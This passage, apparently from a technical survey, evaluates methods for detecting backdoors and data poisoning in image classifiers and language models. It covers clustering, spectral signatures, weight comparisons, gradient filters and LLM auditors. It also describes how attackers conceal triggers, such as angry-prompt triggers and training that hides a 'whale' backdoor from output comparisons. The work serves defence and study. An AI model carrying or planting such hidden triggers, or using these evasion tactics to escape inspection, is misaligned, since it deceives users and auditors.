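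Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Three were triggered by strings, one by any prompt about classical music, and one by any prompt about Elon Musk. Variations in training brought the total to 12 settings, and in 11 of them a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in the list. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales after a fixed string, "whale" came first, followed mostly by common words and fragments such as "for" and "who". The researchers knew which word to look for. An inspector reading the list might notice "whale", but would not learn from it which string was the trigger.

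They also searched for triggers by looking for tokens whose embeddings match the directions that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with only normal answers. The method finds tokens that the model learned to detect, so the inspector still has to insert the word and check whether it changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor that stops refusals, the high ranking of words such as "sorry" and "cannot" was misleading, because they ranked equally high in the control trained in the same way.

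An attacker can hide from these comparisons. Rearranging a model's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the difference in weights useless. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text still works, unless the attacker trains the model not to favour the backdoor's words without the trigger. After such training, "whale" fell from first place to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed first in the weight comparison. An inspector should run both comparisons, since no single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both kinds of evasion.

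| Method | Access needed | Triggers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | Two fixed strings | Detected 41 of 47 backdoored models |
| Counting repeated elements (Wang and colleagues) | Training data with labels, and control of training | Words, sentences, structures and styles | Cut average attack success to about an eighth |
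| Comparing weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the base and fine-tuned models | Three strings, one topic and one person | Ranked a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |

These methods can also make clustering more effective. If a weight comparison points to whales and the inspector has the fine-tuning data, the inspector can collect the answers that mention whales and cluster their prompts. Poisoned examples would make up a much larger share of that group than of the whole dataset, so a trigger such as classical music would be easy to spot.

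## Errors caused by poisoning rate, data and settings

Clustering can miss a trigger even when the attacker makes no effort to hide it. The poisoned examples may be too few to form a cluster, or so many that they are no longer a minority. The opposite error occurs when k-means separates a natural subgroup of a clean class and the inspector mistakes it for poisoning.

Several of these errors appear in a test that Suresh Tamang published in September 2026. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* combined the two classic detectors into one score. Both detectors worked well at low poisoning rates but failed on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the images were poisoned.

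### How the combined detector works

The detector handles each class separately:

1. Score every example with Spectral Signatures.
2. Replace the score with its percentile rank within the class, $r_i$, which runs from 0 to 1.
3. Split the class in two with Activation Clustering, using PCA instead of ICA.
4. Set a flag $f_i$ to 1 for examples in the smaller cluster if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class. Set it to 0 for all other examples.
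5. Average the two results:

$$g_i=\tfrac{1}{2}r_i+\tfrac{1}{2}f_i$$

Tamang tested this on CIFAR-10 and on 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The attack added a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels near the bottom right corner of some images and gave them all the same false label. For each poisoning rate, Tamang trained a small network five times with different random seeds:

| Dataset | Poisoned share of whole set | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Clustering true positive rate | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
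|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.996 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 0.995 | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.960 | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.000 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

*Averages over five runs, from Tamang. The shares of the target class follow from the class sizes. Attack success is the rate before any filtering.*

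The detector can also apply a stricter rule, which marks an example only if it is in a flagged cluster and has a spectral rank of at least 0.9. In one X-ray run, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm, but the stricter rule found only 145. The cutoff caused the entire loss, because only a tenth of a class can have a rank of 0.9 or more, and a tenth of the 1,449 images in this class is 145. The stricter rule will always miss some poisoned examples when they make up more than a tenth of their class, however well clustering and spectral ranking work.

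### When half of a class is poisoned

The rate of 10% is a share of the whole training set, and each CIFAR-10 class originally holds 10% of the images too. By the conversion formula given earlier, the poisoned share of the target class is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.10}=50\%$$

If k-means separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, each cluster holds half of the class. Both are over the 35% limit, so the detector flags neither. Tamang confirmed that the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, but did not check how k-means had divided the class, so we don't know how closely the clusters matched the poisoning.

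The 5% test nearly failed in the same way because the poisoned images made up a third of the class. If clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly, the poisoned cluster would reach the limit at a poisoning rate of about 5.4%.

Raising the limit to 50% would have the same effect as removing it, so the detector would flag one cluster in every clean class. In a half-poisoned class, it could just as easily flag the clean half.

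An inspector could have caught this attack by counting labels. The target class had grown to 10,000 images, while the other nine had shrunk to about 4,400 each. This check works only if the inspector knows roughly how large the classes should be. Otherwise, looking at a few images from each cluster would probably be enough, since one cluster should contain cats, ships and frogs that all have the same label and the same bright square.

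### Why the spectral score fell to 0.545

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks poisoned examples above clean ones:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(\text{random poisoned example scores higher than random clean example})$$

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5. Spectral Signatures scored 0.545 on CIFAR-10, barely better than chance. Tamang does not explain this failure but notes that the 35% limit cannot be the cause, because the spectral score does not use it.

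Part of the decline comes from the percentile ranks. Every class has images with ranks near 1, including the nine classes without any poisoned images. At 10% poisoning, a perfect detector would give the 5,000 poisoned images the ranks from 0.5 to 1, with an average of 0.75. They would outrank all 5,000 clean images in their own class, but only 75% of the 40,000 images in the other classes:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac{5{,}000\times1+40{,}000\times0.75}{45{,}000}\approx0.78$$

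The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.96 at 1% poisoning and 0.85 at 5%. For the X-rays, the maximums are 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90. Spectral Signatures came within 0.01 of all three, so it ranked the images in the poisoned class almost perfectly. The combined score looks much better than the spectral score on the X-rays mainly because the clustering flag makes up for what the percentile ranks lose. Tamang does not claim that the combination beats clustering alone.

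The ranks explain only part of the failure on CIFAR-10. The published figures imply that the AUROC within the target class alone was about 0.97 at 1% poisoning, 0.94 at 5% and 0.58 at 10%, so the method itself became worse at detecting poisoned examples between 5% and 10%.

A likely reason is that Spectral Signatures squares each projection, so it measures how far an example lies from the class average but not on which side. Suppose the trigger shifts embeddings by 10 units. As the poisoned share grows, the class average moves towards the poisoned group:

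| Poisoned share of class | Distance of clean group from class average | Distance of poisoned group from class average |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 33.3% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At 50%, the clean and poisoned examples are equally far from the average and get similar scores, even if the detector has found the right direction. Above 50%, the clean examples would get the higher scores. This result does not contradict the theory of Tran and colleagues, because their separation condition covers only classes with less than half of the examples poisoned.

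Plotting the projections with their signs would test this explanation. Two groups on opposite sides of zero would support it, and a single group would mean the direction was wrong.

### False clusters in clean data

Tamang also ran the detector on unpoisoned data. It raised no false alarms on the X-rays, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 1,731 clean images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. Only the random seed differed between the five CIFAR-10 runs.

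Tamang suggests that some of the trained networks may separate natural subgroups, such as near-duplicate images or visually distinct types within a class, but did not test this. A class of airplanes, for example, could split into planes in the sky and planes on the ground.

If all the flagged images in each run came from a single class of 5,000, the two false clusters held 34.6% and 30.0% of that class, both within the 35% limit. At 5% poisoning, the poisoned images made up 33.3% of their class. Any limit high enough to catch that attack would then also flag at least the smaller false cluster.

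Silhouette scores for poisoned and clean classes can also overlap. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing detector, reports that both kinds of class scored between about 0.08 and 0.14. With a threshold of 0.10, the silhouette rule caught more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged about half of the clean ones. Higher thresholds missed more poisoned classes.

Looking at examples from the cluster is the quickest way to recognise a false alarm. In a false alarm, the images have correct labels and share something ordinary, like a blue background. Images poisoned in a clean-label attack also have correct labels, so any unusual shared feature still needs an insertion test.

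### Small groups and uneven classes

K-means can also leave a small poisoned group inside larger clusters. It looks for the split that reduces the squared error most. If a share $p$ of the class is poisoned and lies at a distance $D$ from the clean examples, separating the two groups reduces the average error per example by

$$p(1-p)D^2$$

The alternative is to cut the clean examples in half along the direction in which they vary most. If they follow a normal distribution with variance $V$ in that direction, this reduces the average error by $2V/\pi$, or about $0.64V$.

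With $D=10$ and $V=9$, as in the earlier example of a rare trigger, splitting the clean examples in half reduces the error by 5.7. Separating the poisoned examples reduces it by 9 if they make up 10% of the class, but by only 1 if they make up 1%. The two reductions are equal at about 6%. Below that rate, k-means splits the clean examples and scatters the poisoned ones across both clusters. With 50 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000, each cluster would contain about 25 of them. The clusters would be nearly equal in size, so the size rule would treat the class as clean.

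The minimum share of poisoned images needed for detection depends on how far the trigger shifts the embeddings. In the X-ray test, clustering found 99.6% of the poisoned images when they made up 3.7% of their class. Spectral Signatures did worse with a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues found that this attack began to work with about 64 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, but the Spectral Signatures filter failed until there were more than about 256. An attacker who poisoned between 1.3% and 4.9% of the class could therefore plant a backdoor that the filter would not remove.

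Detection rates are hard to interpret without the poisoning rate, because published results often come from heavier poisoning. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deliberately used a low poisoning rate and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported for the methods it compared. When it raised the poisoning rate to 10%, detection improved considerably.

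Uneven class sizes can make small groups even harder to find. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, a different team from the one behind *Backdoor Collapse*, shrank nine of the ten digit classes in MNIST and left the tenth large. They then added triggers to images from the small classes and labelled them as the large one. The same number of poisoned images produced a stronger backdoor as the classes became more uneven, while Activation Clustering found fewer of them:

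| Size of large class relative to each small one | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 times | 57.2% | 8.9% |
| 100 times | 31.5% | 0.8% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Results for Activation Clustering, from* RPP.

Dilution may explain part of this. Suppose an attacker poisons 0.3% of the whole dataset. If the target class is twice as large as each of the others, it holds about 18% of the data, and 1.6% of the class is poisoned. If it is 200 times as large, it holds about 96% of the data, and only 0.3% of the class is poisoned.

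The last row needs more caution because two other detectors, which work in different ways, also fell to almost zero there. One of them had flagged every poisoned image and 84.3% of the clean ones when the ratio was 100. The abrupt change suggests that the trained model itself behaved differently, perhaps because each small class had only about 30 images left. The result is still a warning for inspectors, because a detector that flags almost nothing gives the same output as it would on clean data.

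### Tests on quantized models

Companies often quantize a model before using it, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five backdoor defences on models with 32-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and on images of German road signs, and planted a backdoor by relabelling 10% of the images.

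Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures detected no backdoor at any precision, including 32 bits, so the experiment cannot show that quantization made them worse. The reported fall in detection from 20% to 0% at 8 bits comes entirely from Neural Cleanse, a third method that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It detected both backdoored models at 32 bits and neither at 8 bits.

Pandey and Ye suggest that the standard settings may not have suited their experiment, but their protocol has a more basic problem. It gives each detector the model and a set of clean reference images, and Activation Clustering cannot find a poisoned cluster in data with no poisoned examples. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well either method would search a poisoned training set.

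Using the training set would have brought back the problem of large poisoned groups. In CIFAR-10, half of the target class was poisoned. The road-sign data has 43 classes, and if the target class was of average size, about 81% of it was poisoned. At that rate, a rule that treats the smaller cluster as poisoned would flag the real signs.

Rounding to 8 bits probably changed the embeddings very little, since accuracy and attack success stayed the same to one decimal place on both datasets. Rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 52.7%. An inspector who has the original model can avoid these effects by computing embeddings before quantization, which is also when Pandey and Ye recommend running defences.

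### How many flagged examples are poisoned

As the earlier example with 250 poisoned images showed, even a good detector can flag mostly clean ones. How bad this gets depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
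| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged examples are poisoned, or about 15%. This share is called the precision. For a poisoning rate $\pi$ in the whole set,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same detector, precision would be 67% at a poisoning rate of 10% and only 1.8% at 0.1%.

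A precision of 15% can still be useful if someone reads the flagged examples. A random sample of 20 flagged examples has about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned example. At a precision of 1.8%, the chance is about 30%, and the person would need to read nearly 170 examples to raise it to 95%. Reading helps only if the person can recognise a poisoned example, which is easier when the trigger is a white square than when it is an ordinary phrase.

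Deleting everything on the list avoids the reading but removes 4,950 clean examples and still leaves 100 poisoned ones.

The same problem arises when inspecting whole datasets. In Tamang's clean CIFAR-10 test, two of five runs raised a false alarm. Suppose an organisation checks 100 datasets, five of them poisoned, with a detector that catches all five and raises false alarms on 40% of the clean ones. It would get 43 alarms, 38 of them false. However, five runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, and the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 85%.

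### Controls for a credible test

An inspector needs to know how often the procedure raises false alarms. The best way to measure this is to run it on a clean dataset with the same kind of examples, similar class sizes and the same settings. In Tamang's study, only the unpoisoned runs revealed that clustering produced false alarms on CIFAR-10. If no trusted dataset exists, the inspector can at least check whether the suspicious class differs clearly from several others.

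The inspector should also check that the procedure can find a known backdoor, because otherwise a negative result on the real data is not evidence that the data is clean. To do this, the inspector plants a fixed trigger, such as a white square, in a copy of the data, trains a model and confirms that the attack works before running the detector. The test should cover several poisoning rates and state each as a share of both the whole set and the target class. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the whole set corresponds to about 1%, 9% and 50% of the target class, which would cover groups that are too small, detectable and too large.

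Each test also needs several random seeds. In one of Tamang's X-ray runs with 10% poisoning, accuracy on clean images was 46.8%, below the 64.2% that always answering "pneumonia" would have given. The other four runs averaged 82.8%. Someone who had trained only the first model could easily have blamed the poisoning for its low accuracy. Clustering still found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run.

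Repeated runs can also help separate real clusters from false ones. Flagging an image only if it is in a suspicious cluster in at least three of five runs would have removed both of Tamang's false alarms on CIFAR-10. It would probably have kept most of the poisoned images at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, because the true positive rate hardly varied between seeds. Such a rule needs testing on new data before an inspector relies on it, because it is easy to choose one that fits known results.

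Finally, the inspector should filter the data with the planted trigger, retrain from scratch and measure the attack success rate again. The true positive rate cannot replace this step, because a higher rate can still leave more poisoned images in the data. On CIFAR-10, clustering found 91.6% of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%, but it missed 42 images in the first case and about 100 in the second. Tamang measured attack success only before filtering, so we don't know whether either backdoor would have survived.

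The attack's success rate after filtering should be compared with the rate for a model trained on clean data, because that rate is not always close to zero. For one trigger tested by Tran and colleagues, a network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to 8.0% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the rate was 8.2% to 8.3%, so the filter worked about as well as possible.

Another comparison is to remove as many examples at random as the detector removed, then retrain. If attack success falls just as far, the detector contributed nothing. These comparisons require extra training, but the amount can be small for a small model. Le and colleagues needed 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs for 252 combinations of attack and filter settings on code models, about five hours each.

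## Triggers that do not separate from ordinary data

Good controls can reveal poor settings, but they cannot help if the poisoned examples lie among the clean ones. Distributional triggers make this overlap more likely, because they consist of things ordinary users might write. Dutta and colleagues tested six defences, including Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, against a trigger based on angry prompts, and five made little or no difference. However, the test has weaknesses, and a better search might have found the angry prompts.

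### Six defences against an angry trigger

The model was Llama-3.2-1B, with 10% of the whole preference dataset poisoned and 2,000 medoids as triggers:

| Defence | How it works | Seen triggers | Unseen triggers | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.5 | 75.8 | 20.7 |
| Activation Clustering | Filters the training data | 76.4 | 75.2 | 26.3 |
| BEEAR | Retrains the finished model | 74.9 | 72.7 | 24.6 |
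| Spectral Signatures | Filters the training data | 74.1 | 72.5 | 22.7 |
| CleanGen | Checks the output against a reference model | 73.3 | 72.3 | 21.7 |
| ONION | Filters the training data | 69.7 | 70.5 | 21.0 |
| WAG | Merges the model with a clean one | 53.7 | 53.2 | 18.2 |

*Attack success rates and unintended harm rates, in percent, from Dutta and colleagues.*

Each rate comes from 200 prompts, so the difference between two rates near 75% has a margin of error of almost nine points. Success on unseen triggers fell by 0.6 to 5.3 points with the first five defences, which could be chance. The rise in unintended harm after Activation Clustering is also within the margin.

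Only model merging had a clear effect. It averages the weights of the poisoned model with those of a clean one:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{poisoned}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

The result in the table uses $\lambda=0.5$. The success rate was 66.3% with 0.7 and 71.8% with 0.8. Dutta and colleagues call merging only marginally effective, but the success rate after merging should be compared with that of a model that has not learned the angry trigger, not with zero. When they poisoned the same model with a rare token instead, it gave harmful answers to 41.5% of violent requests that contained unseen angry phrases but not the token. If 41.5% is about the right baseline, merging removed roughly two thirds of the trigger's effect, but the share is smaller if a clean model would score lower.

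Merging also needs a clean model, which Dutta and colleagues made by training on the unpoisoned version of the dataset. CleanGen's reference model came from the same clean data. A defender who had that data could train on it and discard the poisoned model. Dutta and colleagues also set ONION's threshold using 50 clean and 50 backdoored examples, which a defender looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

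### Weaknesses in the two filter tests

Dutta and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a separate sentence encoder that was not trained on the poisoned data. Spectral Signatures relies on that training to amplify the trigger. The encoder's vectors may reflect an angry tone, but they cannot contain anything the poisoned model learned, so the test measures only whether the encoder gives the poisoned text unusual embeddings.

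For Activation Clustering, Dutta and colleagues took embeddings from the last layer of the poisoned model, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, split them into two clusters and removed the smaller one. The original method splits each class separately and then checks whether the split indicates poisoning. Dutta and colleagues describe a single split and no such check.

A single split of a whole preference dataset probably follows topic or length. By the formulas in the previous section, separating 10% of the examples at a distance $D$ reduces the average error by $0.09D^2$, while cutting the clean examples in half reduces it by about $0.64V$. K-means prefers the first split only if

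$$D>\sqrt{\frac{0.64\,V}{0.09}}\approx2.7\sqrt{V}$$

The trigger would have to move the embeddings by about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the clean examples along their widest direction. The 2,000 medoids make separation even harder because Dutta and colleagues chose them to cover a varied collection of angry phrases, so the poisoned group may itself be broad.

Every poisoned example contains a violent request, so clustering only the violent prompts would be a better way to group the data. It would remove much of the variation in topic, though nobody has reported trying it. A classifier found 8,578 violent prompts in the dataset, and the attacker altered about 4,250 of them, so the poisoned share is about half of the violent prompts, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. Because of this even split, removing the smaller cluster would be little better than guessing, but a person who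 read a few medoids from each cluster might well notice that the prompts in one cluster kept ending with angry remarks.

The test also has no fixed trigger as a control. Dutta and colleagues had already poisoned the same model with a rare token, so they could have run the same filters on that attack. If the filters had missed the rare token too, the settings would be the likely cause. If they had caught it, we would have evidence that angry phrases are harder to find. Without this control, the results show only that two filters with these settings left the backdoor working in one small model. We can't conclude that the angry prompts failed to form a group in the model's embeddings, or that distributional triggers are harder to detect than fixed ones.

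### When poisoned data could be natural

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue that, without assumptions about the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data, a general problem that even a perfect clustering method would face.

Suppose that 100 negative film reviews in a training set end with the words "paper lantern". An attacker may have added the phrase, or the reviews may come from a critic who dislikes most films and ends every review that way. The two training sets could be identical, so any detector that receives only the training set must give the same answer in both cases. A model would also learn the same association from either one.

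We can state the limit more generally. Let $P_{\text{attack}}$ and $P_{\text{natural}}$ be the probabilities with which an attack and an innocent process produce each possible dataset. For any detector that judges whole datasets,

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le d(P_{\text{attack}},P_{\text{natural}})$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of datasets. If the processes produce the same datasets equally often, $d=0$. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would then also raise false alarms on 90% of innocent datasets.

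Detectors avoid this limit by assuming a difference between attacks and natural data. Exclusionary reclassification assumes the poisoned labels are false, the size rule assumes poisoned examples form an unusually small cluster, and Spectral Signatures assumes they cause most of the variance. These assumptions are often reasonable, but an attack can violate any of them.

The argument applies only to information in the dataset. If the inspector knows that one new account submitted all 100 reviews in a single night, the two explanations are no longer equally plausible. An inspector may also still be able to find the phrase and remove its effect without knowing which explanation is correct. A company would not want its chatbot to help angry users commit violence, whether it learned to do so from a malicious annotator or by accident.

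It may also be impossible to recover the attacker's intention from the model. The model that Hughes and colleagues trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to other US politicians, and nothing in its behaviour showed which triggers the attacker had chosen and which came from the model's generalisation.

### Backdoors in normally trained models

Some models have working triggers although nobody poisoned them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these natural backdoors. They look for a single transformation $g$, such as adding a patch or a word, that sends inputs from a victim class to a target label $y_t$:

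$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)),y_t)\big]\le\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\big(h(g(x)),h(x)\big)\le\beta$$

The first condition requires the model $f$ to assign the target label to most of the changed inputs. The second limits the size of the change, where $h$ gives a suitable description of the input and $\Phi$ measures distance. $\Phi$ counts the changed pixels for a patch and compares style for an image filter. The limit is meant to ensure that a person would still classify the input as before. The model must also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

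Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. An ordinary image classifier assigned 93.8% of 50,000 validation images to one class when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film review classifier's result for 90% of test reviews.

Existing scanners, which were built for planted triggers, found at most 65 natural backdoors in the same models. Part of the gap arises because the new search also covered patches that change from image to image and alterations spread across the whole picture. The new search's total also depends on the limits $\tau$ and $\beta$, and stricter limits would lower it.

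A natural backdoor leaves no group of poisoned examples for clustering to find. Tao and colleagues searched for inputs that exploit the trained model, so the triggers may not occur in the training data. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the model's architecture and the way it learns.

An inspector who finds a working trigger in a downloaded model needs to run the same search on several trusted models of the same type, as a baseline, to see how often it finds equally effective triggers. The trigger's size is a poor guide to whether someone planted it. In one comparison by Tao and colleagues, the planted patch covered 4.6% of the image, about five times as much as the natural one.

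Repairing the model does not require knowing where a trigger came from. Tao and colleagues report that retraining against the triggers from their search removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Backdoors designed to avoid detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some backdoors, no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

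Unlike in data poisoning, the attacker trains the model and delivers it to the victim, so inspecting the training data would not help. The result applies very broadly when the inspector can only query the model, but if the inspector also has the weights, the proof covers only particular types of network built on random features. The proof does not show that the trigger in a poisoned chatbot is invisible in its embeddings.

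Attackers who supply only data can also deliberately reduce the separation between poisoned and clean embeddings, as Qi, Xie and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023).

Recent detection scores show how large the effect of concealment can be. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested detectors on backdoored retrievers, the models that find documents for a search system. They measured how far each detector's AUROC, in percent, lay from the chance level of 50:

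$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{AUROC}_i-50\right|$$

| Backdoor | Detector | Before concealment | After concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Activation Clustering | 41.2 | 23.8 |
| Untargeted | Spectral Signatures | 46.5 | 29.3 |
| Targeted | Activation Clustering | 35.3 | 30.6 |
| Targeted | Spectral Signatures | 40.4 | 26.2 |

*Values of* $\Delta$ *from Xu and colleagues. The maximum is 50.*

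Concealment weakened the signal but did not remove it. If every run had an AUROC above 50, a $\Delta$ of 29.3 would correspond to an average AUROC of 79.3, well above chance. But $\Delta$ ignores whether an AUROC is above or below 50. Two runs with AUROCs of 90 and 10 would give a $\Delta$ of 40, even though the detector in the second run tended to rank clean queries as more suspicious than triggered ones. An inspector who did not know the trigger could not tell whether high or low scores indicated it, so $\Delta$ may overstate how useful the detectors would be.

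### Filtering by gradients instead of embeddings

If embeddings do not separate the poisoned examples, the inspector can look at how training on each example would change the model. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the weights of the output layer, which turns the model's last internal vector into a score for every possible token. The filter runs before fine-tuning, so the model need not have learned the backdoor.

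The method takes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_j$ of this gradient (computed on part of the matrix to save time), converts them to shares and calculates their entropy:

$$q_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l} \qquad\qquad \bar H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}q_j\ln q_j$$

The score $\bar H$ is 0 if the gradient has only one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. For example, with four singular values instead of 16, shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% give a score of 0.51, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92. The method plots the distribution of scores and removes the examples above the valley between its two peaks. If there is no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

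The paper attributes high scores to the gradient spreading over more directions when the model must learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from a poisoned example. In this explanation, a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a Bible-like style. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after retraining was zero. A separate test on unpoisoned data measured false alarms:

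| Dataset | F1 with 10% poisoned | Clean data kept by *GradSentry* | Clean data kept by CUBE | Clean data kept by gradient clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 69.7–73.4 | 89.4 | 79.5 | 52.5 |
| FreebaseQA | 99.8–99.9 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 95.7 |
| CoQA | 99.6–99.7 | 99.9 | 56.8 | 77.6 |
| NQ | 97.4–97.7 | 99.4 | 91.2 | 91.7 |

*Results in percent. The F1 scores are for the* GradSentry *filter and cover all four triggers. The last three columns come from datasets without poisoned examples.*

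On WebQA, the F1 scores imply that 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean. Gradient clustering flagged no clean examples when 10% of WebQA was poisoned, but it discarded almost half of the examples in unpoisoned data (last column), which is a familiar problem with clustering.

*GradSentry* also reports that the filter found every poisoned example when 1% to 90% of the whole set was poisoned. The filter scores each example separately, so it does not need the poisoned ones to be a minority. Its average F1 score fell to 82.4% at poisoning rates of 5% or less, because false alarms lower the score more when there are few poisoned examples. At the false alarm rate from unpoisoned WebQA, a dataset with 1% poisoning would produce about ten false alarms for every poisoned example.

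The choice of weights matters. With one set of weights from the middle of the network, the automatic threshold gave an F1 score of 18.2%, the same score as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. The best possible threshold gave 95.4% with the same weights, so their gradients did contain a signal, but the automatic threshold was in the wrong place.

### Does the gradient score detect backdoors or long answers?

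Every poisoned answer in these experiments ended with the same invitation to click a link, so each was longer than the original answer. This alone could raise the score. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the gradient of the output weights is

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-y_t)\,h_t^\top$$

where $h_t$ is the model's last internal vector at token $t$, $\hat y_t$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y_t$ marks the correct token. Each token adds a matrix with only one direction, so the sum has at most $T$ nonzero singular values. For answers of up to 16 tokens, the score therefore cannot exceed

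$$\bar H\le\frac{\ln T}{\ln 16}$$

The limit is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.5 for four and 0.75 for eight. On FreebaseQA, the best threshold was about 0.76, so no answer of eight tokens or fewer could exceed it, regardless of content. Clean answers to trivia questions are often just a name or a date, so the filter may have worked largely by finding the longer answers. Adding a harmless ending of the same length as the backdoor's to some clean examples would test this, as would using a backdoor that changes the answer without lengthening it.

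CleanGen's results also suggest that the attacker's output affects detection. In the *GradSentry* experiments, CleanGen reduced attack success to 0.3% or less for all four triggers, including the Bible style, but lowered accuracy considerably. Against the angry trigger of Dutta and colleagues, the success rate remained at 72.3%. A clean reference model would probably be very unlikely to produce a fixed link, whereas a harmful answer consists of fairly ordinary sentences. The Bible-style result is therefore weak evidence that the gradient filter would catch the angry attack.

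The gradient score has a further difficulty with preference data. As in the influence-function argument, direct preference optimization gives each example a gradient that is a multiple of $\phi$, which compares the preferred answer with the rejected one. Swapping the two answers replaces $\phi$ with $-\phi$ and changes the multiple:

$$-\beta\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\phi \quad\longrightarrow\quad \beta\,\sigma(s)\,\phi$$

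Here $\beta$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than its reference model does. The new gradient is a multiple of the old one, so all its singular values change by the same factor, and their shares and the entropy stay the same. The score therefore could not detect the swapped answers, though it could detect whatever difference the angry remark made to the internal vectors. *GradSentry* doesn't claim to cover this case, because its experiments use only supervised fine-tuning.

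### Using a language model as an auditor

Instead of comparing vectors, an inspector can ask a language model to read the examples. Dutta and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on 450 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. They gave it three levels of information:

- The generic auditor knew only about backdoors in general.
- The distribution-aware auditor was supposed to know that the trigger was emotional, but not how it appeared in the text.
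- The oracle auditor had a description of the signs, such as an abrupt change of tone or angry language unrelated to the request.

The auditor found more poisoned examples and raised fewer false alarms when it had better information. But the rules printed for the distribution-aware auditor are the same as those for the generic one and do not mention anger, so it is unclear what caused the improvement between those two levels. With only 50 poisoned examples, a true positive rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

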